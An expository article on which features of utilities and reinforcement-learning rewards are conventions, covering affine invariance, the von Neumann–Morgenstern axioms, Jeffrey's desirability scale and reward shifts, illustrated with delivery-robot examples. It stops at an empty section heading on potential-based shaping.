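# Relative and absolute reward scales in decision problems

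## Utilities, rewards and the decision problems they describe

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a company, a machine) should choose, given what it wants and believes. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Both fields represent what the agent wants as numbers, which decision theorists call utilities and reinforcement learning researchers call rewards. In both, the agent tries to make these numbers as high as possible on average. Some features of the numbers reflect the agent's preferences, while others are conventions, like the zero on the Celsius scale, and it takes some care to tell them apart.

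Two delivery robots can each deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late, or break it. The penalty robot receives −1, −2 and −3 for these outcomes, and the prize robot receives 3, 2 and 1. The robots make the same choices, even though one receives only negative rewards and the other only positive ones. Each of the prize robot's rewards is the penalty robot's plus 4, and adding the same number to every outcome's reward doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

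Dropping the minus signs would have been another matter. That would give 1, 2 and 3, and a robot that prefers broken parcels.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An *outcome* is one complete way things can turn out for the agent. How much an outcome must include depends on what the agent cares about. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) contrasts chess, where only the final result counts, with gymnastics and diving, where the whole performance does. Two dives that end at the same spot in the water can therefore be different outcomes.

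A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A delivery route that usually gets the parcel there on time but occasionally breaks it is a lottery, even though nobody is gambling. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. The *expected value* of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 50 + 40 + 90, or $180. The average payout over a great many tickets would be close to $180, though no single ticket pays that amount.

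A cautious person may still prefer a certain $170 to this lottery without violating decision theory. Her preferences, rather than her money, are represented by a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four consistency conditions. The cautious person's utility rises more and more slowly as the dollar amount increases.

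If the robots' numbers are utilities in this sense, the two robots agree when outcomes are risky as well as when they are certain. Suppose a short cut across a building site gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.7 and breaks it with probability 0.3, while the main road always makes it late. For the penalty robot, the short cut has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−3) = −1.6, compared with −2 for the road. For the prize robot, it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, compared with 2 for the road. Both robots take the short cut, which is better by 0.4 in each case.

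The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude. To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. A utility of −1 only places an outcome above those with −2 and below those with 0, and does not mean that the agent dislikes it.

### Problems that unfold over time

The parcel example involves a single choice. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with agents that choose repeatedly, where each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state, and receives a *reward*, the number that follows a single step. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each state.

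What the agent tries to maximise is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards from some step onward. Usually this sum is discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a robot needs two steps to cross a yard, each with a reward of −1, and then receives 10 at the door. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and the return is 8. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts and the return is −1, so the robot would choose to stand still if that gave a reward of 0. Following a remark by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, γ can be read as a probability of survival: γ = 0.9 has the same effect on the expected return as a 10% chance, after every step, that the process ends.

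Any step can involve chance, so the agent has to work with expected returns. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, or *Q-value*, is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.

Suppose the robot's policy at the edge of the yard is to cross it, which gives that state a value of 6.2. There is also a side door, which is open half the time. If it is open, the robot receives the 10 at once. Otherwise it loses a step, with a reward of −1, and is back at the edge of the yard. The Q-value of trying the side door is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 6.2), or 7.29. This is more than 6.2, so the policy of crossing the yard is not optimal. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value in any state.

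A policy in effect turns a state into a lottery over whole histories of states and actions. Each history has a return, and the state's value under the policy is the expected return. Return therefore plays the same role in a sequential problem as utility does in a single choice.

A utility function cannot always be written as a sum of rewards. Researchers in reinforcement learning commonly assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of rewards, an assumption they call the reward hypothesis. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for it to hold. If the agent is known only to have a utility function, every history may need its own number, because what the agent wants next may depend on what has already happened. If the past does not affect how the agent compares futures, each step needs only two numbers, a reward and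 a multiplier that applies to everything afterwards. (In ordinary discounting, the multiplier is the same at every step.) To get a plain sum of rewards, they had to add a stronger condition called additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. Describing an agent by its rewards therefore assumes more about it than describing it by its utilities.

Sequential problems also differ in whether they stop. *Episodic* problems can end in a terminal state, after which no more rewards come. Chess is episodic, with a reward of +1, −1 or 0 at the end for a win, a loss or a draw. Lecture slides from McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) describe a dialogue in the same form, with what the speakers have said so far as the state and the next word or sentence as the action. *Continuing* problems go on forever, or for so long that the end doesn't matter, as when a controller keeps a chemical plant at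 the right temperature. In a continuing problem, γ normally has to be below 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up without limit if γ is 1, but to 10 if γ is 0.9.

A designer can sometimes pose the same task as either an episodic or a continuing problem. A standard example is keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The episodic version might give a reward of +1 for each step until the pole falls. The continuing version might give −1 at each fall and 0 the rest of the time, with discounting. Although only the episodic version gives positive rewards, the agent does best in both by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

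### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All measurement raises the question of how much of a number is convention, and psychologists faced it before computer scientists did. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation, and could not agree on what "measure" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to settle such disputes by asking which changes to the numbers preserve the information they represent. The more of these changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers contain about what was measured.

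Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal* scale. They give the order in which the runners arrived but not the gaps between them, so the winner may have been ahead by a second or by ten minutes. Relabeling places 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9 would lose no information. An ordinal scale allows any *order-preserving transformation*, meaning any change of the numbers that keeps larger ones larger, such as squaring positive numbers.

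Temperature in Celsius is on an *interval* scale, where differences between values are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F. Whether a temperature is negative also depends on the scale, since −5 °C is 23 °F. The changes that an interval scale allows are the *positive affine transformations*, which multiply every number by the same positive factor and add the same constant to all of them. Squaring the numbers is not allowed because it can make equal differences unequal.

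Length is on a *ratio* scale. Multiplying by 2.54 converts inches to centimetres, but adding a constant is not allowed, because zero means no length in either unit. It makes sense to call one plank twice as long as another. A single subject, such as time, can involve both interval and ratio scales. Calendar dates, as Stevens noted, are on an interval scale, since different calendars start from different years, while periods of time are on a ratio scale.

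Utility scales, like the Celsius scale, have an arbitrary zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. According to the entry's *Notes to Decision Theory*, one such assumption would be that a rational agent's preferences must include some privileged option with a utility of zero. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful. The standard theory has no such option, so the penalty robot's numbers and the prize robot's numbers describe the same preferences.

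An ordinal scale is too weak for expected utility, because an expected value is a kind of mean. Stevens listed the median among the statistics suited to an ordinal scale, but the mean only for interval and ratio scales. The claim that "only the ordering matters" is true of outcomes when choosing among outcomes that are certain. Under risk, it has to refer to the ordering of lotteries, and for decisions made over time, to the ordering of policies.

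A positive affine transformation of rewards consists of *scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive factor, and a *shift*, which adds the same constant to every reward. The shift adds its constant once per step, not once per outcome. Unlike the zero of the Celsius scale, which is arbitrary, the zero point for rewards can therefore matter when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts.

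### Best policy, speed of learning and meaning

People who argue about whether negative rewards are special are often asking different questions. One may be asking which policy is best, another how fast a learner will find it, and a third what a negative reward means for whoever receives it.

The best policy depends only on the problem's states, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor, so someone could in principle work it out by hand before any robot moved. The two delivery robots have the same best choice, regardless of their software.

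The speed of learning also depends on the software. Many learning programs keep an estimate of each action's Q-value and start all the estimates at zero. Suppose a prize robot with such a program tries, on its first day, a route on which parcels always break. It receives 1, the worst possible reward, but this still raises its estimate for that route above the zeros of the untried routes. If the program always picks the highest estimate, the robot will keep taking that route and breaking parcels. The penalty robot receives −1 even for a parcel delivered on time, which pushes the estimate below zero, so it tries something else. The shift of 4 therefore greatly changes what the robots do in their first week, even though it doesn't change which choice is best.

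Researchers treat such offsets as a practical problem. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that subtracting the average reward from every reward makes standard learning methods robust to any constant offset, which suggests that offsets otherwise affect these methods. People also seem to be sensitive to the zero point. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) describe an earlier experiment by two of them in which people chose repeatedly between two options and learned fastest when the better option had a positive expected value and the other a negative one.

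It is harder to tell what a number means for its recipient, because choices do not settle this even for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which two people rank three holiday destinations in the same order and would accept exactly the same gambles between them. For one person, the worst destination may be torture and the best a dream, while for the other all three are bad and one is merely less bad. Their utility functions can still be identical. With machines, it is also unclear whether a reward is good or bad for the recipient at all; an essay on the ethics of reinforcement learning on the website Reducing Suffering has a separate section on positive and negative welfare. An observer who saw only the final choices of the two delivery robots could not tell them apart, so any evidence that −1 is unpleasant to receive has to come from something other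 than the robot's choices.

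## What a preference ordering fixes about the numbers

### Choices between certain outcomes

An agent that chooses only among outcomes that are certain needs only a ranking. A delivery robot that ranks a parcel on time above a late one, and a late one above a broken one, makes the same choices whether the outcomes are numbered 3, 2 and 1, or 9, 4 and 1, or 1000, 2 and −7. Economists call any such assignment an *ordinal utility function*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finite set of options has one exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. *Complete* means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Transitive* means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. One can assign the numbers by putting the options in order and counting up from the worst.

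Counting doesn't work when the options vary continuously, as delivery times do. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that, roughly speaking, complete and transitive preferences still have an ordinal utility function if they are also continuous. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any option close enough to A over any option close enough to B.

Some orderings fail this test, and no numbers fit them. Suppose a robot ranks deliveries by damage, however slight the difference, and uses time only to break ties. Each level of damage would then need its own interval of numbers, running from the slowest delivery to the fastest, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of damage. But damage varies continuously, and the points on a continuous scale can't all be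 put in a numbered list as the fractions can, so there are more levels of damage than fractions. The robot's ranking therefore has no ordinal utility function, even though it is definite.

When an ordinal utility function exists, every order-preserving transformation of it represents the same preferences, and no other function does. Suppose u and v represent the same preferences. Outcomes with equal u-numbers are equally good, so they also have equal v-numbers, and an outcome with a higher u-number always has a higher v-number. The rule that converts u-numbers into v-numbers therefore preserves their order. Under certainty, the sizes of the numbers, the gaps between them and their signs are therefore conventions.

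### What changes when outcomes are risky

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how economists known as ordinalists argued for giving up utility as a numerical magnitude. This threatened the idea of maximising expected utility, which requires averaging numerical utilities. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utilities than their order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

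An example shows what the order leaves out. A robot's utility is 10 for delivering a parcel on time, 6 for delivering it late and 0 for breaking it. If the robot takes the main road, the parcel is always late. If it takes a shortcut, the parcel either arrives on time or breaks, each with probability 0.5.

| Numbers | On time | Late (main road) | Broken | Expected number for the short cut | Choice |
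|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | Main road |
| u² | 100 | 36 | 0 | 50 | Short cut |
| 2u − 30 | −10 | −18 | −30 | −20 | Main road |

Squaring the numbers keeps the three outcomes in order but reverses the choice. It increases the gap between late and on time from 4 to 64, but the gap between broken and late only from 6 to 36, so the chance of arriving on time is now worth the risk. Doubling the numbers and subtracting 30 makes them all negative but doesn't change the choice. In the SEP's example, changing one number is enough to reverse the comparison. The average of 2 and 4 is higher than that of 0 and 5, but lower than that of 0 and 10.

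The squared numbers are valid utilities for a robot that ranks the three outcomes in the same order but takes more risks than the original. They would also represent the original robot's preferences if it compared lotteries by averaging the square roots of its numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Limits on how utilities can be transformed always assume that the agent compares lotteries by their expected utility.

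Squaring the expected utilities *after* calculating them also preserves the ranking, since the main road then has 36 and the short cut 25. Any order-preserving transformation of the numbers for whole lotteries does the same, as it does for certain outcomes. But transforming the outcomes' utilities before averaging them can change the ranking.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Of the four conditions, or axioms, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries.

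The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to swap C for A. She then has A again but has lost the payment. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. For instance, according to the SEP, it is doubtful that an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

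The third axiom, *continuity*, concerns probabilities, unlike Debreu's condition of the same name. If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a small improvement. As the SEP points out, many people who say they would never accept any chance of death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though a car might hit them on the way.

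*Independence*, the fourth axiom, says that whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which is better. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place. People often violate this axiom. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in the 1950s, and the SEP tells a version of it with 100 numbered tickets:

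| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L₂ | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because L₂ is safe, and L₃ to L₄, because both are risky anyway and L₃ has the bigger prize. No utilities can produce this pair of choices. If L₂ has a higher expected utility than L₁, subtracting the shared 0.66 × u($2400) from both sides leaves

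0.34 × u($2400) > 0.33 × u($2500) + 0.01 × u($0).

If L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄, subtracting the shared 0.66 × u($0) from both sides gives the reverse of the earlier inequality. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't help, because no choice of utilities avoids the contradiction.

Some philosophers reply that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2400 is a different outcome from just winning nothing, since it comes with regret. The two choices are then consistent, but redescribing outcomes this way could make any choice consistent. Others, such as Lara Buchak, replace independence with a weaker condition. Psychologists have developed theories of what people actually do, including prospect theory, which treats outcomes as gains and losses. The results below about zero and unit hold for agents that satisfy all four axioms. How closely any real person satisfies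 them is an open question.

### How a lottery measures the middle outcome

Suppose an engineer can watch what the robot does but cannot see its rewards of 10, 6 and 0. She knows how the robot ranks the three outcomes and wants to know where "late" lies between the other two. She offers it the main road or a short cut, and varies the short cut's chance of success. The robot takes the main road when that chance is below 0.6, takes the short cut when it is above 0.6, and is indifferent when it is exactly 0.6.

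She can choose any number she likes for "broken" and any higher number for "on time", but those two choices fix the number for "late". With 0 and 1, "late" must get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. With 0 and 10 it must get 6, and with −30 and −10 it must get −18. The SEP gives a similar example with three holidays, where a trip to Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they get 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4.

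The same reasoning proves the theorem's uniqueness clause. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, and let x be any outcome at all. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives b with probability p and otherwise w. If u is a utility function for this agent, then u(x) = p·u(b) + (1 − p)·u(w), and therefore

p = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

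Now take a second utility function, v, for the same agent. It has to satisfy the same equation with the same p, because p comes from the agent's choices and not from anybody's numbers. Setting the two expressions for p equal and solving for v(x) gives

v(x) = a·u(x) + c,

where a = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and c = v(w) − a·u(w). The factor a is positive, since b is better than w on both scales. Any two utility functions for the same agent therefore differ by a positive affine transformation. For the table's 10, 6, 0 and −10, −18, −30, the factor is 20/10 = 2 and the constant is −30.

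Conversely, changing every outcome's utility from u to a·u + c keeps all lotteries in the same order if a is positive. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so its expected utility changes from E to a·E + c. A negative a reverses the order, and a = 0 makes the agent indifferent among all lotteries.

Every positive affine transformation preserves the ratios of differences between values, because the constant cancels in subtraction and the factor cancels in division. On the robot's original scale, the step from late to on time is 10 − 6 = 4 and the step from broken to late is 6 − 0 = 6, a ratio of 2 to 3. On the all-negative scale the steps are 8 and 12, again 2 to 3. Squaring the original values changes the ratio, since the steps become 64 and 36. The ratio also determines the odds at which the robot will gamble. It takes the short cut when the odds of success are better than 6 to 4, or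 a probability above 0.6.

The ratios of the utilities themselves depend on the scale. "On time" has 10/6 of the utility of "late" on one scale and 10/18 on the other, so "1.67 times as good" reflects the choice of scale rather than the robot's preferences. The engineer could also put the zero at "late" and write 4, 0 and −6. The robot would then seem to face a gain and a loss, but it would still require a success probability of 0.6 to take the short cut.

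### Games and bargaining

In a game, the outcome for each player also depends on what the others do. Game theorists call the utilities payoffs, and a negative payoff is no more special here than in a single choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each spends a year in prison. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets three years. If both confess, each gets two years. Suppose each suspect cares only about his own sentence, and each year in prison adds −1 to his payoff.

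| What happens | Payoff to this suspect | The same plus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | −1 | 2 |
| He stays silent, the other confesses | −3 | 0 |
| He confesses, the other stays silent | 0 | 3 |
| Both confess | −2 | 1 |

The left-hand column looks like a game about punishment and the right-hand column like a game about prizes, but in both, a suspect does better by 1 if he confesses, whatever the other does. So both confess, even though both would have been better off if neither had. This pair of actions is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only his own action.

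The players do not need to share a scale. If an analyst left one suspect's payoffs in years but multiplied the other's by 10 and added 7, the equilibrium would be the same, because no player's decision involves comparing his own utility with someone else's. For the same reason, preferences alone don't fix the total payoff of an outcome. Measured in years, the total is highest when both suspects stay silent, at −2. Multiplying only the second suspect's payoffs by 10 changes that total to −11, which is lower than the total of −3 when he alone confesses. Adding up payoffs across people requires a further assumption about how to compare them.

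The "zero" in "zero-sum game" is also partly a convention. Chess is zero-sum if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Tournaments score them as 1, ½ and 0, so the two players' scores always add up to 1, but this gives them no reason to play differently.

A change to the payoffs can alter the players' preferences without altering the equilibrium. Suppose an analyst adds 2 to each suspect's payoff whenever the other suspect confesses. A suspect can't control what the other does, so confessing is still better by 1 in either case. But each suspect's payoff is now 0 if both confess and −1 if both stay silent. Both still confess in equilibrium, but there is no longer a dilemma because they now prefer that outcome to mutual silence. Only a positive affine transformation of all of a player's payoffs preserves his preferences between every pair of outcomes and lotteries.

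Adding a constant to utilities can change a choice unless the constant is added to every outcome, including any left out of the payoff table. Suppose a suspect could also flee the country, with a utility of −1.5. If he expects that both suspects would otherwise confess, which gives him −2, he flees. Adding 3 to both utilities gives 1.5 for fleeing and 1 for confessing, so he still flees. If the analyst adds 3 only to the outcomes in the table, fleeing stays at −1.5 while confessing rises to 1, and the suspect appears to prefer staying.

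Bargaining theory makes such an outside option explicit. John Nash's model of 1950 has two people who can agree on any of a range of deals, and a *disagreement point*, which consists of the utilities they get if they fail to agree. From a short list of axioms, Nash derived that they should choose the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from disagreement. Suppose a violinist and a pianist can earn $1000 by playing together. Alone, the violinist would earn $200 and the pianist nothing. If utility equals dollars for both, the violinist's share x maximises (x − 200) × (1000 − x), which gives her $600 and the pianist $400. Each gets $400 more than without a deal.

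Adding 500 to every one of the violinist's utilities changes x to x + 500 and her disagreement utility from 200 to 700, so the difference between them stays the same. Doubling her utilities doubles the product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the largest product. Nash made this invariance one of his axioms. But adding 500 only to her utilities from deals, with her disagreement utility still at 200, lowers her share in the best deal to $350, because the new utilities describe a different violinist who enjoys duets so much that she will give up money to play them.

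The disagreement point, not zero, separates deals worth accepting from deals worth refusing, and each side measures its gain from it. It is the outcome in which the two musicians go their separate ways, and it can have any number. The pianist's number for it is 0 only because the example counts dollars.

### Jeffrey's zero point

One well-known theory does seem to have a zero built in. In *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey assigned utilities, which he called desirabilities, to propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. "It will rain" has a desirability, and so does "I take the short cut". The desirability of a proposition is its value as news: how good or bad it would be to learn that it is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

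U(X or Y) = (P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

A tautology is a statement that is true no matter what, such as "it will rain or it won't". It is never news to anyone, so Jeffrey proposed to give it a desirability of 0. Any statement X together with its negation makes up a tautology, and their probabilities sum to 1. So P(X)·U(X) + P(not X)·U(not X) = 0, or

U(not X) = −(P(X)/P(not X))·U(X).

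If X is good news, its negation has to be bad news. If a lottery ticket has a 1 in 1000 chance of winning, and winning has a desirability of 999, then losing has a desirability of −(0.001/0.999) × 999 = −1. This fits how people feel about lottery tickets, since losing is only slightly bad news to a holder who expected it.

One could fairly object that requiring a tautology to have a desirability of 0 introduces the privileged zero that the standard theory was supposed to lack. We could then no longer add a constant to every desirability, the sign of a desirability would separate good from bad, and it would make sense to call one thing twice as good as another.

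The answer depends on what the zero measures. Since a tautology covers every possibility, its desirability is the average desirability of all of them, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. It is, in other words, how well the agent expects things to go on the whole. Good news is whatever is better than that. On a scale that hasn't put this level at 0, the formula still holds for differences from it:

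U(not X) − U(T) = −(P(X)/P(not X)) × (U(X) − U(T)),

where T is the tautology. "Twice as good" therefore means "twice as far above what the agent expected", which is a ratio of differences. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory prevents an agent from measuring from the same place. It only has to treat its present prospects as a lottery and subtract that lottery's expected utility from everything.

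A zero of this kind moves whenever the agent learns something. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz gives an example with two equally likely possibilities, worth +1 and −1, so the tautology has value 0. The agent then learns that the bad possibility is true. If the possibilities keep their values, the tautology's value falls to −1. If the tautology has to stay at 0, the bad possibility's value rises to 0 because it is no longer news, although the agent likes it no better than before.

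Fixed values and the moving zero are each consistent on their own, but they can't be combined. Learning X leaves its desirability unchanged on fixed values, but sets it to 0 on the moving zero. Accepting both results for the same scale would imply that every proposition had a desirability of 0 from the start, which is absurd. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2014, from Jeffrey's own account, that the desirability of X changes when the agent learns X, because X is then no longer news. Schwarz replies that this is true only on the moving zero.

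Some intuitions fit a scale whose zero moves, and others fit a scale whose zero is fixed. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to someone. If she already has B, she should pay $5 for A, not $10, which fits the moving zero. But if desirability is how happy she would be with the whole situation, then A on top of B should count for the full $10, which fits the fixed zero. Schwarz compares arguing over which scale is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison seems right, because a price is always the difference between having something and not having it, so we can't use prices to find where zero is.

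Nor can Jeffrey's zero change a choice. Suppose a short cut has a utility of 8 on the robot's original scale, because it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the main road has 6. In Jeffrey's theory the robot's own actions are propositions too, with probabilities of their own. If the robot thinks it equally likely to take either route, the tautology has 7, and subtracting this leaves +1 for the short cut and −1 for the road. If it is 90% sure that it will take the short cut, the tautology has 7.8, and the two routes have +0.2 and −1.8. Either way the short cut is better by 2. The signs say which route is better than the robot's forecast of its own behaviour, and the robot doesn't need that forecast in order to choose. (Some philosophers doubt that an agent can sensibly have probabilities for its own actions at all; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Levi against the idea, and Joyce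 and Rabinowicz in its defence.)

When a positive desirability means above average, the rule "do whatever has a positive desirability" picks the better of two options, but it may not pick the best of three, since two of them can be above the average. The agent then has to compare those two with each other, and subtracting the same number from both doesn't change which is higher.

### Why Jeffrey's theory fixes less

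Jeffrey's theory is less able to support statements like "twice as good" than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Their lotteries come with known probabilities, but Jeffrey's theory has to derive both the probabilities and the desirabilities from the agent's preferences between propositions, and those preferences may not be enough to separate the two.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem in the 1960s. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, it needs two special conditions. *Averaging* says that "X or Y", where the two exclude each other, is never better than both or worse than both. *Impartiality* is more technical and makes it possible to tell when two equally good propositions are also equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that he had no independent argument for impartiality, writing that "The axiom is there because we need it". If preferences meet all these conditions,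 some set of probabilities and desirabilities represents them, but usually more than one set does.

Suppose a robot awaits a report that will be good, neutral or bad. The left side of this table gives the probability and desirability, U, of each possibility. To get the numbers on the right, we multiply each probability by 1 + U/2 and divide each desirability by the same factor.

| Report | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
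|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The new probabilities sum to 1, and the tautology still has a desirability of 0. Probability times desirability hasn't changed in any row, so for any combination of reports, such as "good or neutral", the new desirability is U/(1 + U/2), where U is the old one. This increases with U, so the combinations keep their order. The two sets of numbers therefore describe the same preferences, even though the good and bad reports are equally likely on the left and the good report is three times as likely as the bad one on the right.

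This is a *fractional linear transformation*, which has the general form (aU + b)/(cU + d), with a matching change to the probabilities. It doesn't preserve ratios of differences. The steps from bad to neutral and from neutral to good were equal, and now they are 2 and 0.67. It also doesn't preserve ratios measured from Jeffrey's zero. "Good" had three times the desirability of "good or neutral" (1 against 1/3), and now it has 2.33 times as much (2/3 against 2/7). It does preserve the sign of each desirability, but the sign depends only on whether the agent prefers the proposition to the tautology, which is part of the ordering.

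Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains when this freedom disappears. The new probability is a weighted sum of the old probability and the old probability times desirability, and it must never be negative. When desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only the old probability itself meets this requirement, so the probabilities are unique and desirability is unique up to a positive affine transformation. For example, the factor 1 + U/2 is negative for any proposition with a desirability below −2, and any other factor that depends on U is also negative for some proposition. If desirabilities have an upper or a lower limit, other weighted sums can meet the requirement.

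The probabilities can also be made unique in other ways. Leonard Savage's theory also starts from preferences alone, and yields unique probabilities and utilities that are unique up to a positive affine transformation. But it requires the agent to have preferences about some odd options, such as one that guarantees a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain. James Joyce prefers to add conditions on which propositions the agent finds more probable than others, and considers it a merit of Jeffrey's theory that preferences alone don't determine the probabilities. Richard Bradley gets a unique result by letting the agent also have preferences about "if … then" statements. All three approaches fix the ratios of utility differences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does, and leave the zero and the unit to convention.

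## Which changes to step-by-step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Since the return serves as the utility in sequential decision problems, a positive affine transformation of the return leaves the best policy unchanged. But designers write rewards for single steps, and a change that looks mild at each step can alter the ranking of returns. The effect of many such changes is easy to calculate in continuing problems, where every history is infinitely long and γ is below 1.

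### Why the order of single rewards is not enough

Suppose a robot can choose between two deterministic plans. The first gives rewards of 3 and then 3, the second gives 0 and then 5, and both give 0 at every later step. Without discounting, the first plan is better, with a total of 6 against 5. Squaring each reward keeps 0, 3 and 5 in the same order but changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the second plan becomes better. The same reversal happens with discounting at γ = 0.9, where the totals are 5.7 and 4.5 before squaring and 17.1 and 22.5 after.

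Under risk, the gaps between utilities matter because the agent averages over probabilities. Adding up discounted rewards over time makes the gaps between rewards matter in the same way. If we multiply the return by 1 − γ, it becomes a weighted average of the rewards. For γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and they sum to 1 as probabilities do. Even a plan without risk is therefore evaluated like a lottery over its own rewards, so squaring the rewards can change which plan is best, just as squaring utilities can change which lottery is best.

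The order of single-step rewards is enough to determine the best policy only in special cases. For example, if a robot chooses once between a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step, squaring the rewards can't change the best choice, because the robot never has to give up reward at one step to gain it at another.

### Scaling and shifts

Multiplying every reward by a positive factor a multiplies the return by a:

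ar₁ + γar₂ + γ²ar₃ + … = aG.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant a also multiplies the value of every state under every policy by a, so the best policy stays the same.

Adding a constant c to every reward gives

(r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …).

If S is the sum in brackets, then S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1 − γ). The value of every state under every policy therefore rises by c/(1 − γ).

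For example, a robot at a loading bay receives 1 for every step it waits there, with γ = 0.9. It can also move to a depot, which takes one step with a reward of 0, and then receive 1.2 for every step it waits there. Staying at the bay forever is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If we subtract 5 from every reward, staying gives −4 per step forever, which is worth −40. Moving gives −5 once and then −3.8 per step forever, which is worth −5 + 0.9 × (−38) = −39.2. Moving is still better by 0.8, even though all the rewards are now negative.

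The shift is harmless because the robot collects the constant equally often whatever it does. (In an episodic problem, where its actions may affect the number of steps, a shift can change the best policy.)

The zero point is a convention in this problem, but the discount factor γ can change which plan is best. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 2 and moving only 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so the robot should stay. The two plans are equally good when γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and moving is better above that. Changing γ to make the numbers more convenient may therefore change the robot's objective.

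### Potential-based shaping

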